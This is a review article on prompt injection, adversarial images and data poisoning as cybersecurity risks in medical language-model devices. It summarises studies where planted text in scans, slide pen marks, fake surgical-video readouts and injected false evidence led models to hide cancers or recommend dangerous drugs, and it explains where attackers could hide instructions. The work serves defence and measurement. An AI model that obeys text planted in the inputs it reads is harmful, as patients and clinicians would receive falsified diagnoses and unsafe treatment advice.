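# Prompt injection and adversarial inputs as cybersecurity risks in language-model medical devices

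## How instructions reach a language model inside a medical device

Prompt injection is input text that a language model treats as an instruction, against the intention of the developer or user. It can happen wherever software gives a model text that strangers can write. In medicine that text may be a referral letter, a clinical note or a few words inside a scan, and a doctor or patient may act on the model's answer.

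A large language model is a program that has learned the relationships between words from huge amounts of text. It writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also takes images as input and answers in text. Software built on either is a language-model medical device if it has a medical purpose and meets the legal definition of a device. In the United States, meeting that definition depends largely on whether the maker intends the software to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. According to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepared for a committee of outside advisers, device makers usually adapt a general-purpose "foundation model" from another company and may find it hard to learn what data and training methods went into it.

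In the hypothetical example used below, a hospital has a program, called the drafter, that drafts chest X-ray reports. When a radiologist opens a study, the drafter sends the image and the patient's earlier notes to a vision-language model. The model returns a draft, which the radiologist corrects and signs.

### One sequence, several authors

The drafter assembles each request from parts that different people wrote. First comes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to use a particular format, compare with earlier studies and flag urgent findings. The radiologist's request comes next. Then the program adds outside content, meaning the image, the old notes and perhaps a guideline passage that it looked up. In most designs, the image becomes a sequence of numerical units alongside the words. The program joins everything end to end, and the model predicts what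 should follow.

To a language model, an old note reading "compare with the film from March" is the same kind of input as the developer's line about comparing with earlier studies. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that inside the model there is only ever a "next token". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack completely, because a properly built query keeps the database from ever running the typed text as a command. He doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent protection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model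 applications to the same lack of separation between data and instructions.

Telephone networks once had this flaw too. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that they carried control commands and voices on the same line, so whistling into the receiver could trigger a command. Engineers fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s.

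Developers wrap each block of text in tags that give its role (developer, user, outside content), and they train models to use outside content in their answers without obeying instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Style outweighed the tags: text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as "own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was tagged as coming from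 the user.

Models often do ignore planted commands. When Ye and colleagues tested 100 attacks through a web page, plain hidden commands worked at most 2 percent of the time on most models, though 26 percent of the time on one. They think the models have memorised what common attacks look like, without tracking who is speaking. Two of their results favour that reading. When they reworded a successful attack to keep its argument but remove its imitation of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61 to 10 percent, although the wording should not have mattered to a model that knew where the text came from. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, success rose from 2 percent where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where it measured the most. These were general-purpose models, not medical products, but a device built on such a model has no obvious way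 to avoid the problem. Labels and warnings in the prompt are still worth having, but they "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### The kinds of attack

Suppose the film shows a collapsed lung and the drafter leaves it out. Several attacks could cause this omission. They differ mostly in what the attacker had to control, which is also how Vassilev and colleagues classify them.

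In **direct injection**, the user types the instruction. For example, someone at the workstation enters text that overrides the developer's rule about urgent findings. They need only access to the request box.

A **jailbreak** is an attack by the user meant to bypass restrictions on the model's output. For example, a user might get the drafter to recommend drug doses even though its developer had instructed it not to. Many jailbreaks work by direct injection, so the terms overlap, and researchers use them loosely. The user often wants the forbidden answer for himself, in which case nobody has deceived him.

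**Indirect injection** arrives inside content that the model reads, and the user is usually the victim. An attacker can plant an instruction in an earlier note without ever using the drafter. Weeks later, a radiologist makes an ordinary request and gets a draft that follows the instruction. David C gives an example from recruitment, in which hidden text in a CV directs the screening software to approve the candidate.

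An attacker creates an **adversarial perturbation** by computing small changes to an image's pixel values that alter the model's output, though the image may look the same to a person. A filter that searches for suspicious sentences cannot detect the perturbation because it contains no readable text. An image can also contain written instructions, and if the model follows them, the attack is indirect injection even though it also arrives through the image.

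**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The drafter might have learned to call any film with a particular corner mark normal, even if every instruction it receives in use is innocent. The drafter's maker may struggle to detect this because the model came from another company. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who offer ready-made models with hidden behaviour, and cite research in which such behaviour survived further training by the buyer. Some researchers also call a document "poisoned" when someone has planted text in it for a model to look up later. If nobody trains the model on that document, the attack is indirect injection when the planted text gives a command, and falsification when it only states a falsehood.

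### Seven routes into the drafter

The design determines how many of these routes are open. A drafter that receives only pixels closes most of them, but it also can't use the patient's history, and that ability is a major reason to buy one.

**Image pixels.** Anyone who can alter the file between the scanner and the model can put instructions in the pixels: an intruder on the hospital network, an insider, or an outside clinic that supplies the image. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes 2019 research in which Mirsky and colleagues added signs of lung cancer to some scans in DICOM, the standard medical image format, and removed them from others. It also cites work that found DICOM systems open to the public internet. A radiologist viewing the image would probably notice large lettering but might miss faint lettering, and a computed perturbation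 may be invisible.

**Image file metadata.** Besides the image, a DICOM file contains text fields, such as the patient's name, a description of the study and comments. Scanner software, technologists and the sending hospital fill these in. A viewer typically displays only some of them, so if the drafter passes the others to the model, the model reads text that the radiologist never sees. An engineer inspecting the files might notice this text, but nobody has a reason to look for it in ordinary clinical work.

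Notes from other hospitals can contain text written by any clinician or clerk with permission to write there, or by anyone who can change a message on the way. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* recounts that in 2018 Dameff and colleagues built a tool that read and manipulated messages in HL7, a standard for exchanging clinical data. An attacker therefore may not need special skill with language models. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, explains that ordinary tampering with stored data can become an injection when data and instructions share a prompt. A doctor who read the whole record might notice an out-of-place sentence, but the drafter is partly meant to spare doctors that reading.

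The referring practice writes scanned referrals, and the patient may carry or forward them. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) lists white text on a white background, tiny fonts, metadata and invisible characters among the places to hide instructions in documents. Its cases come from the courts. In Connecticut, a man without a lawyer hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him, and he lost his electronic filing privileges when it was discovered. The case matters for medicine because the man had a stake in the outcome and needed hardly any technical skill. White text is lost when a clerk scans a paper letter, because it leaves no ink on the page. It remains in a letter sent as a digital file, but the person who opens the file sees a normal referral.

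Patients can write instructions to the model in their messages, as can a relative or thief with the login. Someone who wants an earlier appointment may paste in a trick from the internet without meaning harm. A nurse who reads the message would see the trick, but if the drafting tool automatically collects recent messages as background, a nurse may never read it.

**Retrieved web or guideline text.** Many products look up passages when they receive a request and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). A website's owner can put text into the prompt this way, as can anyone who breaks into the site or edits the hospital's own document library. *MPIB* (2026), a test set for prompt injection in medicine, covers two channels, retrieved documents and the user's message. In the document channel, the attacker controls a document but not the question or the system prompt. The radiologist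 sees a draft and perhaps a respectable-looking citation. A changed guideline affects everyone whose request retrieves it, rather than the one patient affected by a changed note.

If the radiologist opens the drafter as a web page, a browser extension with enough permissions can alter the request before it leaves the computer. The extension's developer could do this, as could anyone who later buys or hijacks it. The altered text reaches the model as a message from a properly logged-in user, so even a model that perfectly separated users' instructions from document text would obey it. The radiologist may see nothing unusual on the screen, and the unusual request would appear in the server's log under the radiologist's name.

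### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons between these rates are close to meaningless, and their reasons apply directly to medical studies.

The number of tries matters most. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89 percent for their own attack and 31 percent for a rival. Huang and colleagues' attack drew 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the rival drew only one. With 392 tries, an attack that works once in a hundred succeeds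 at least once 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

For the drafter, the right way to count successful attacks depends on how the attack reaches the model. A doctored film is probably read only once, but a patient typing into a chat window can keep trying. An attack that works on 5 percent of messages would succeed at least once in 20 independent messages about 64 percent of the time.

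Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *MPIB* scores both whether the model followed the planted instruction and whether its behaviour stayed clinically safe. A model that adds a harmless phrase on command has followed the instruction without harming a patient. If one product added harmless phrases in 70 percent of attacks and another gave dangerous doses in 20 percent, those rates would not show which product is safer.

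A person, or more often another program, then has to judge each answer, and the judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected reported rate is (share of real successes that the judge catches) × *a* + (share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each can still report 60 percent for the first and 46 percent for the second, because it wrongly counts more successes than it misses on the first and misses more than it wrongly counts on the second.

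A small demonstration still has value. Getting one altered scan past a model proves that the route exists, even if it gives little evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

### Why an attack differs from an ordinary error

Language models also make errors when nobody is attacking them. FDA uses "hallucination" for erroneous or false content that a model generates while answering a prompt, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude simple inaccuracy from their catalogue of attacks. The missed collapsed lung could come from an attack or a hallucination, and the draft might be worded identically in both cases.

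Ordinary errors and attacks differ in what a hospital can infer from past performance. Suppose a model that drafts radiology reports missed 2 percent of collapsed lungs in testing. If future films resemble the test films, the hospital can expect about the same miss rate and staff its checks accordingly. An attacker, however, can choose the case, perhaps one particular patient, and whether the draft hides a finding or invents one that leads to needless treatment. He can also choose the timing, such as a busy night shift or the month after acceptance testing ended. Because he doesn't pick films at random, the 2 percent miss rate doesn't limit how often he succeeds.

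Routine monitoring is a poor way to catch this because one extra miss in 10,000 reports raises the overall error rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Unlike random errors, attacks often take practice, and David C expects most attackers to have to refine theirs before they work. He recommends logging enough of a model's inputs, outputs and failed actions to spot the early attempts. This helps most when attackers practise on the hospital's own system, since practising on a copy of the model elsewhere leaves the hospital no failed attempts to find.

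## Text hidden in cancer images and surgical video

Medical images often have writing on them, such as a radiographer's left-side marker on an X-ray, a pathologist's note on a glass slide, or equipment settings displayed over surgical video. Since 2024, researchers have tested how vision-language models respond when this writing is false or contains instructions about what to report.

### Eighteen cancers and an instruction to report none

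Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, believed that nobody had studied prompt injection in medicine before. They collected one image from each of 18 patients with a confirmed and highly visible cancer. The images were of six types, with three patients for each: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic views of the gut, and stained tissue under a microscope. Between June and September 2024 they sent the images to commercial models through chat websites and through APIs, which let programs use a model directly. Each request asked for a description of the image and supplied a template for the answer.

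They then repeated the requests with an added instruction to report no disease. They typed it into the request, wrote it on the image beside the scan, or wrote it on a separate image sent just before the scan in the same conversation. The lettering on the images was large and clear, tiny, or almost the same black as the background. They ran every version three times.

The researchers excluded Google's Gemini 1.5 because it refused to process radiology images. They kept the other four models because these named the organ correctly in 59 to 80 percent of attempts. A licensed physician judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

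| Model (version date) | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core (May 2024) | 41% | 92% | 51% |

Clusmann and colleagues calculated the success rates in the last column by subtracting the miss rate without injection from the miss rate with it, so they are not the share of attempts that worked. Claude 3's success rate is listed as 33 percent, although its two miss rates differ by 35 points. Subtracting avoids counting cancers that the model would have missed anyway, but it also makes weak models look better. Reka Core missed more cancers under attack than any other model, yet the attack's success rate is lower for Reka Core than for GPT-4o because Reka Core already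 missed 41 percent without an injection. A hospital would probably care more about how many cancers the model still reports. GPT-4o reported 78 percent of them without an injection and 11 percent with one.

The miss rate rose significantly in all four models, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is not. Eighteen patients is a small sample, and asking about the same picture three times doesn't add patients. The stated total is 594 attacks, but the counts beside the four miss rates add up to 509. An earlier version, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024), used nine liver patients and 297 attacks, and reported success rates of 18 percent for Claude 3 and 36 percent for Reka Core. Both rates were 15 points higher in the larger version.

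The success rate also varied by image type, from 32 percent for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61 percent for microscope slides, but three patients per type are too few to rank the types reliably. The placement of the instruction seems to have mattered more. It did less harm on an earlier image than on the scan itself or in the request, possibly because a model that has already written about the instruction is more likely to trigger its own safeguards.

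### Faint lettering

Clusmann and colleagues describe the faint and tiny lettering as "non-obvious to human observers" but report no test of this. The physician judged the models' answers, and they do not report how many radiologists looked at the altered images or noticed the writing. The claim is plausible for near-black letters on black, but radiologists routinely adjust brightness and contrast while reading a scan, which could make the letters visible.

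GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers with faint lettering as with clear lettering. Claude 3's miss rate fell from 69 percent with clear lettering to 14 percent with faint lettering, and Claude 3.5's fell from 58 to 33 percent. Resistance to a suspicious instruction would not by itself explain Claude 3's result, because 14 percent is well below the 35 percent it missed with no planted text, and faint text has no obvious way of improving detection. Chance probably explains some of the gap. The number of attacks also works out at three per patient, too few for every combination of placement and lettering, so the comparison may partly be between different patients. Claude 3 may also have been unable to read the faint letters.

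When a planted instruction has a low success rate, the model may have failed to read it, or may have read it without following it. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) measured the two separately, using ordinary documents turned into images. Models were asked to copy out a planted passage in some runs and given their normal task in others, to see whether they followed the instruction. When Qwen had copied the passage correctly, it followed none of the commands to add something to its answer and only 3.7 percent of the commands to change the format. However, it followed commands to replace its answer on most images. Qwen could therefore read some instructions without following them. If a medical model is safe only because it can't read small print, a successor that reads small print better may lose that protection.

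A much larger study by a different group tested the opposite error, in which a model reports a cancer that isn't there. The oncology experiment couldn't show this because every image in it contained a cancer. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, tested ten models on detecting tumours in 600 brain MRI studies. (OCR, optical character recognition, is the reading of text in images.) When the images contained a visible planted radiology report, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free study. With hidden text that they describe as imperceptible to human reviewers, the median false-positive rate was 84 percent, compared with roughly 41 percent on clean images. Defensive instructions in the prompt lowered this rate to 67 percent, but three models still reported a tumour in every tumour-free study.

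### A second look at the same picture

Clusmann and colleagues tried three remedies in the oncology experiment. The first was a sentence reminding the model of its ethical duties. In the second, they gave the model's answer to another copy of the model and told it to search the image for malicious content and correct the answer if necessary. The third combined both. None of them worked for Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical reminder did help Claude 3.5, reducing the share of injections that succeeded from 64.8 to 27.8 percent.

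Using a second model as a check, as hospitals already do with second readers, is less reliable when both models read the same planted text. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in software that sorts skin photographs into cancer and non-cancer. The software finds the five most similar photographs in a library of diagnosed cases and takes the majority diagnosis. A vision-language model then examines the photograph and the retrieved cases and gives its own answer. If the two answers differ, the software can raise an alarm.

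They wrote a faint false diagnosis across the lesion in 344 test photographs and compared two designs. One had to shrink the whole photograph before searching the library with it. In their illustrated example, this left the letters 2.6 pixels high, too small for the search to read reliably. The other design cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching, so the letters stayed 9.1 pixels high and misled the search as well. Both parts of the system gave the same wrong answer in 35 percent of cases with the whole photograph and 55 percent with the crop.

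With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers must agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Among the cases where at least one part was wrong, comparing the answers could catch 57 percent in the whole-photograph design and only 29 percent in the cropping design. On unaltered photographs, the two designs were almost equally accurate (76.6 and 77.2 percent, averaged over cancer and non-cancer cases), so a manufacturer that tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer either. The same pattern appeared in photographs from a hospital in Argentina, where both parts were wrong in 31 percent of cases with the whole-photograph design and 49 percent with the cropping design.

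Paul and colleagues got better results with a program that detects writing and makes no diagnosis. It flagged 83 percent of the altered photographs at a setting meant to flag 5 percent of clean ones. However, it would miss an adversarial perturbation, and it depends on clean images having no text, but in some departments they do.

### Pen marks on pathology slides

Pathologists routinely write on glass slides. They circle the tumour for a colleague, note how many lymph nodes contain cancer, or mark the area that the genetics laboratory should sample. When the hospital scans the slide, the ink becomes part of the image.

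In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024) first measured how often pathology slides have pen marks. In 3,795 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public research archive, an average of 11.6 percent had them, ranging from 0.9 percent for ovarian cancer to 32.8 percent for prostate cancer. Slides for a research archive may have been cleaned or cropped, so five German pathology institutes also checked at least 100 random cases each from the previous five years. Of the institutes' slides, 18.1 percent had marks, and two thirds of those had readable text, so roughly one slide in eight had words or numbers that a model could read.

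They then made three versions of each of 42 slides, with a true label, a false label or no label. The labels were handwriting, added digitally to a blank area beside the tissue. In October and November 2024 the researchers tested Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these slides. The models had to judge how far a bowel tumour had grown, count the cancerous lymph nodes of breast cancer patients, or name the mutation in a thyroid cancer.

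Without labels, average accuracy on the three tasks was 52, 31 and 64 percent, mediocre but better than guessing. With a false label, all three models scored 0 percent. With a true label, both Claude models scored 100 percent and GPT-4o scored 84 percent. The researchers also asked the models to flag anything inconsistent or unusual in the image, but false labels produced significantly more flags than no label only in the thyroid task.

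Logos were a less direct hint but had almost the same effect. The researchers invented a prostate cancer centre and an ovarian cancer centre, put their logos, which contained no information about the patient, in the corner of 30 slides, and asked the models which of five organs the tumour came from. The models were right 18 to 43 percent of the time without a logo, 90 to 100 percent with the matching logo, and 0 to 9 percent with the wrong one.

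The researchers also told the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks. Accuracy with misleading text stayed between 0 and 6.5 percent across all the tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy with true labels rose from 91 to 100 percent, but it should have fallen if the model had stopped reading them.

Clusmann and colleagues call these marks "incidental" prompt injections. Strictly speaking, a pen mark isn't an injection, because it contains no instruction. A model that obeyed instructions only from its developer and user could therefore still accept a wrong note on a slide, since it is supposed to use such notes as information.

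Relying on a pathologist's note is defensible because, as the researchers point out, the note is usually right. But a laboratory that already has the pathologist's answer gains nothing from a model that copies it. A model is useful when the note is wrong, and in this experiment the models failed in all of those cases.

The fault needs no attacker, because an authorised pathologist can cause it by writing on the wrong slide during routine work. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss the risk by arguing that few people would want to tamper with a stranger's scan, or that an intruder would first have to break into the hospital network. With the chest X-ray drafter, a technologist might leave the previous patient's annotation on a film, and passwords and encryption would not stop the wrong words from reaching the model.

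Pen marks can also make test results misleading. If a manufacturer's test slides carry correct labels, the model may score close to 100 percent by reading them, and the score would be a poor measure of how well it recognises cancer. The model could then do much worse in a hospital that doesn't mark its slides, even if nobody made an error.

### False readouts in surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) moved from still images to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. Clusmann and Kather worked on both this study and the earlier cancer and pathology studies, so it is more an extension than an independent replication.

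The researchers chose 100 clips of about 30 seconds from public recordings of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy. The models had to find a sponge, needle or specimen bag left in the body, spot bleeding or a polyp, identify the stage of the operation, rate the surgeon's handling of tissue, or judge whether a surgeon removing a gallbladder had exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely. In one version of the attack, the researchers added a false statement to the request. In the others, they put a box in the top right corner of the video that imitated the status display of a detection program and showed a false result. The box appeared in the first frame, the last frame, the first half of the clip or the whole clip.

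All runs took place in February 2026, with three for each clip and version. The table shows the share of correct answers across all tasks.

| Model (version date) | No attack | False text in request | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
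| o4-mini-high (April 2025) | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B (March 2025) | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

The single-frame results are the most troubling for anyone relying on a person to notice the false readout. Most of the clips ran at 25 frames a second, so the readout appeared for a twenty-fifth of a second, too briefly for most people to read. It still lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high by 26 points when it appeared in the last frame. Qwen's accuracy fell more when the readout was in the first frame than when it was in the last, which suggests that the model gives early frames more weight.

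The researchers looked at bleeding more closely, using ten clips that showed it and ten that didn't. A false readout of no bleeding, shown throughout the clip, made every model miss some real bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, falling from 100 to 77 percent correct, and Qwen did worst, falling to 42 percent. False alarms were just as easy to cause, and much easier with Qwen, which correctly recognised 70 percent of the clips without bleeding at first but only 3 percent when the readout falsely indicated bleeding.

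They also disguised the false text, either as an extra line among the equipment readings or as small red letters. Both Gemini models resisted these versions better than the large box, scoring between 83 and 93 percent on clips with real bleeding. o4-mini-high scored 50 percent whether the false text appeared as an equipment reading or in the box. Zhang and colleagues conclude that staff watching the screen are not a sufficient safeguard. That may well be right, but, as in the oncology experiment, they do not report testing whether a surgical team would notice the text.

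Finally, they asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood in writing before giving a verdict. Under attack, the models made errors in these assessments too, more often on flow and quantity than on colour. Zhang and colleagues infer that the false text distorts what the model perceives, rather than only overriding its conclusion. This is possible, but the written steps are also part of the model's answer, so a model that was already likely to answer "no bleeding" might describe the blood to match. Writing out the steps was not a reliable defence either. It raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42 to 67 percent but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50 to 37.

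### From general models to medical devices

The oncology, pathology and surgical studies all tested general-purpose models, and none of the models in the pathology and surgical studies had approval for clinical use. In the oncology and pathology studies, the researchers added no system prompt, though a device maker normally would. A device may also crop or shrink the image, restrict the possible answers, or use a model with further medical training. The miss rates in these studies therefore can't be used as estimates for any particular device.

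A device would not necessarily do better, as the effects of cropping show. When Paul and colleagues put the false text in the margin of the photograph, cropping removed it before the library search, and both parts were wrong in no more than 9 percent of cases. When the text lay across the lesion, cropping made the attack harder to detect. The oncology researchers put their text beside the scan, so a product that trimmed the borders might have escaped that attack while remaining open to one with the text a few centimetres further in.

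People also hope that medical training will protect models. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a statement on the pathology study from the Dresden research centre EKFZ for Digital Health, says the researchers presume that models trained specifically on pathology would be less prone to these errors. They had tested only general commercial models. The little evidence available on medically trained ones isn't encouraging. In the cropping design, LLaVA-Med, a small open model trained on biomedical images, gave wrong answers that stayed stable over repeated runs in 48 percent of attacked cases, against 40 percent for a general Qwen model of similar size. Paul and colleagues caution that LLaVA-Med was also worse at using the software's tools, which may account for part of the gap. A large commercial product might behave quite differently.

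The age of the models is a stronger objection. In the medical injection studies that name and date their models, the newest is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025. Akbasli and colleagues do not name their ten models in the abstract. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, improved on the image-reading skill Gemini 2.5 Pro had already shown, while GPT-5.1 still gained no statistically significant benefit from seeing the images. That examination included no injected text, so it doesn't show whether newer models resist it.

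Newer models may be less easily misled by false text. With a false readout throughout the clip, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 52 points of accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30. In the oncology experiment, Claude 3.5 was the only model that responded to an ethical reminder. But a few months later, a newer version of Claude 3.5 scored 0 percent with false pen marks, so resistance to a command to hide a cancer didn't extend to marks that looked like a colleague's. A newer model might also read small or faint text that an older one missed.

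These experiments also don't measure how likely a deliberate attack is, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are. The pen-mark counts come from real hospitals, so accidental markings are easier to plan for. A manufacturer could add true and false annotations to its own test images and run them through the finished product, with the same cropping and resolution as patients' images. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the underlying model, because the new model might read annotations that the old one couldn't.

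## Instructions inserted into medical-advice conversations

Unlike a radiologist, who can check a draft report against the film, a patient who asks a chatbot what to take for nausea usually has nothing to check the answer against. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested how models answer such questions when someone has secretly added text to the patient's message. Press coverage of the main result, a 94.4 percent success rate for the injections, gave the wrong number of conversations.

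### Twelve patients and a bad treatment for each

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, each pairing a patient's condition with a treatment that a model should not recommend. Five of the researchers, all board-certified clinicians, agreed on a harm level for each scenario. They considered how serious the consequences would be, whether doctors could reverse them, and whether regulators warn against the treatment.

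| Harm level | Unsafe recommendation | Type of added text |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes, high blood pressure, or an infection in pregnancy | Context-aware |
| High | Red ginseng for cancer or rectal bleeding; oxycodone for a severe cough, with or without fever | Context-aware |
| Extremely high | Oxycodone for a tension headache or dental pain; meperidine for a patient taking a monoamine oxidase inhibitor; thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy; methotrexate with ginseng in pregnancy | Fabricated evidence |

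The main worry in the moderate scenarios was that patients would take red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and delay effective care. Oxycodone and meperidine are opioids. Meperidine can kill a patient who also takes a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, and methotrexate, a drug for cancer and arthritis, can cause birth defects and miscarriage.

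Context-aware text drew on what the patient had already said to make the bad treatment look like a sensible next step. The Greek news report *Θεαματικά λάθη ιατρικής συμβουλής από πλατφόρμες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (in.gr, 2026) gives the example of a flu patient whose altered message falsely claims that oxycodone has helped before. Fabricated evidence consisted of invented guideline passages or meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) credited to reputable sources.

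An invented study, like a false pen mark on a slide, contains no instruction. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a paper on protecting groups of medical AI agents, still treats it as prompt injection, on the grounds that injected text "need not give an instruction". Lee and colleagues call their additions "injection instructions", so the false evidence probably came with an instruction to use it. They have published only a redacted template for the thalidomide scenario, which limits misuse but makes the experiment hard to repeat.

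Every conversation had six turns: the patient's complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice. In the attacked conversations, a program added the injected text to the patient's message at the third turn. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn, and checked again at the sixth. The article does not explain who or what judged the answers.

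The study tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small, cheap models. Although the article refers to "commercial medical LLMs", all three are general-purpose. Each model was given each scenario three times with the added text and three times without it.

### 102 of 108 conversations

Testing twelve scenarios on three models, three times each, produced 108 attacked conversations. An equal number of unattacked controls brought the total to 216. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations, or 94.4 percent.

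The press release from the lead researchers' hospital, Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), gives the 216 conversations and then the 94.4 percent without mentioning controls. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) goes further and reports unsafe responses in more than 94 percent of tested interactions. in.gr correctly describes half the conversations as controls. The mistake is an easy one to make, because the article's own summary puts both numbers in one sentence. Counting the four unsafe answers that the researchers report among the controls, the models gave unsafe advice in 106 of 216 conversations, or 49 percent. (Another passage in the article mentions only one unsafe control answer. The rate is below 4 percent either way.)

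| Model | Unsafe at the main recommendation | Unsafe at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku. It refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, and the other three failures were attempts to make it recommend oxycodone for a cough. But it recommended methotrexate in pregnancy every time. Lee and colleagues suggest that its safeguards may include a keyword filter. That would fit the results, because thalidomide is notorious and a list of forbidden drugs might well include it but omit methotrexate. Three refusals are weak evidence of protection, though, because an attack that worked 70 percent of the time would still fail three times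 in a row in about one of every 37 sets of three attempts.

The attack succeeded in all 27 conversations at the moderate harm level, 42 of 45 (93.3 percent) at the high level and 33 of 36 (91.7 percent) at the extremely high level. The list of scenarios has four at the high level and five at the extremely high level, which should give totals of 36 and 45 instead. The researchers may have swapped the two labels or moved a scenario between them. The discrepancy hardly affects the results, because the attack failed three times at each of these levels and the two success rates differ by less than two percentage points.

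The researchers used fabricated evidence in every extremely high scenario and context-aware text in all the others. They explain that context-aware text alone often failed with the drugs most dangerous in pregnancy. The design therefore can't show that models guard against thalidomide barely better than they guard against ginseng. The similar rates may only mean that the researchers used a stronger attack on the better-defended cases.

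That remark also suggests that they had tried weaker attacks and dropped them before the count began. If so, 94.4 percent is the success rate of attacks already known to work fairly well. Testing only those attacks is a reasonable way to imitate a prepared attacker, but it overstates how often a careless one would succeed. The ginseng conversations also raise the average, because the attack succeeded in all 45 of them. Without those, the rate is 57 of 63, or 90 percent.

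Cruder inserted text has a smaller effect. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases, in which a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 percent. The models often chose that drug without the advertisement, so this measures bias more than danger. Still, the advertisement had this effect without being hidden or disguised as evidence.

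### When the patient asks whether it is safe

By the sixth turn the patient had asked about safety, and the models still gave the unsafe recommendation in 75 of 108 attacked conversations. Chat programs normally send the model the whole conversation with each new message, so the text added at the third turn would still have been in the prompt when the model answered the safety question, and nothing would have marked it as inserted.

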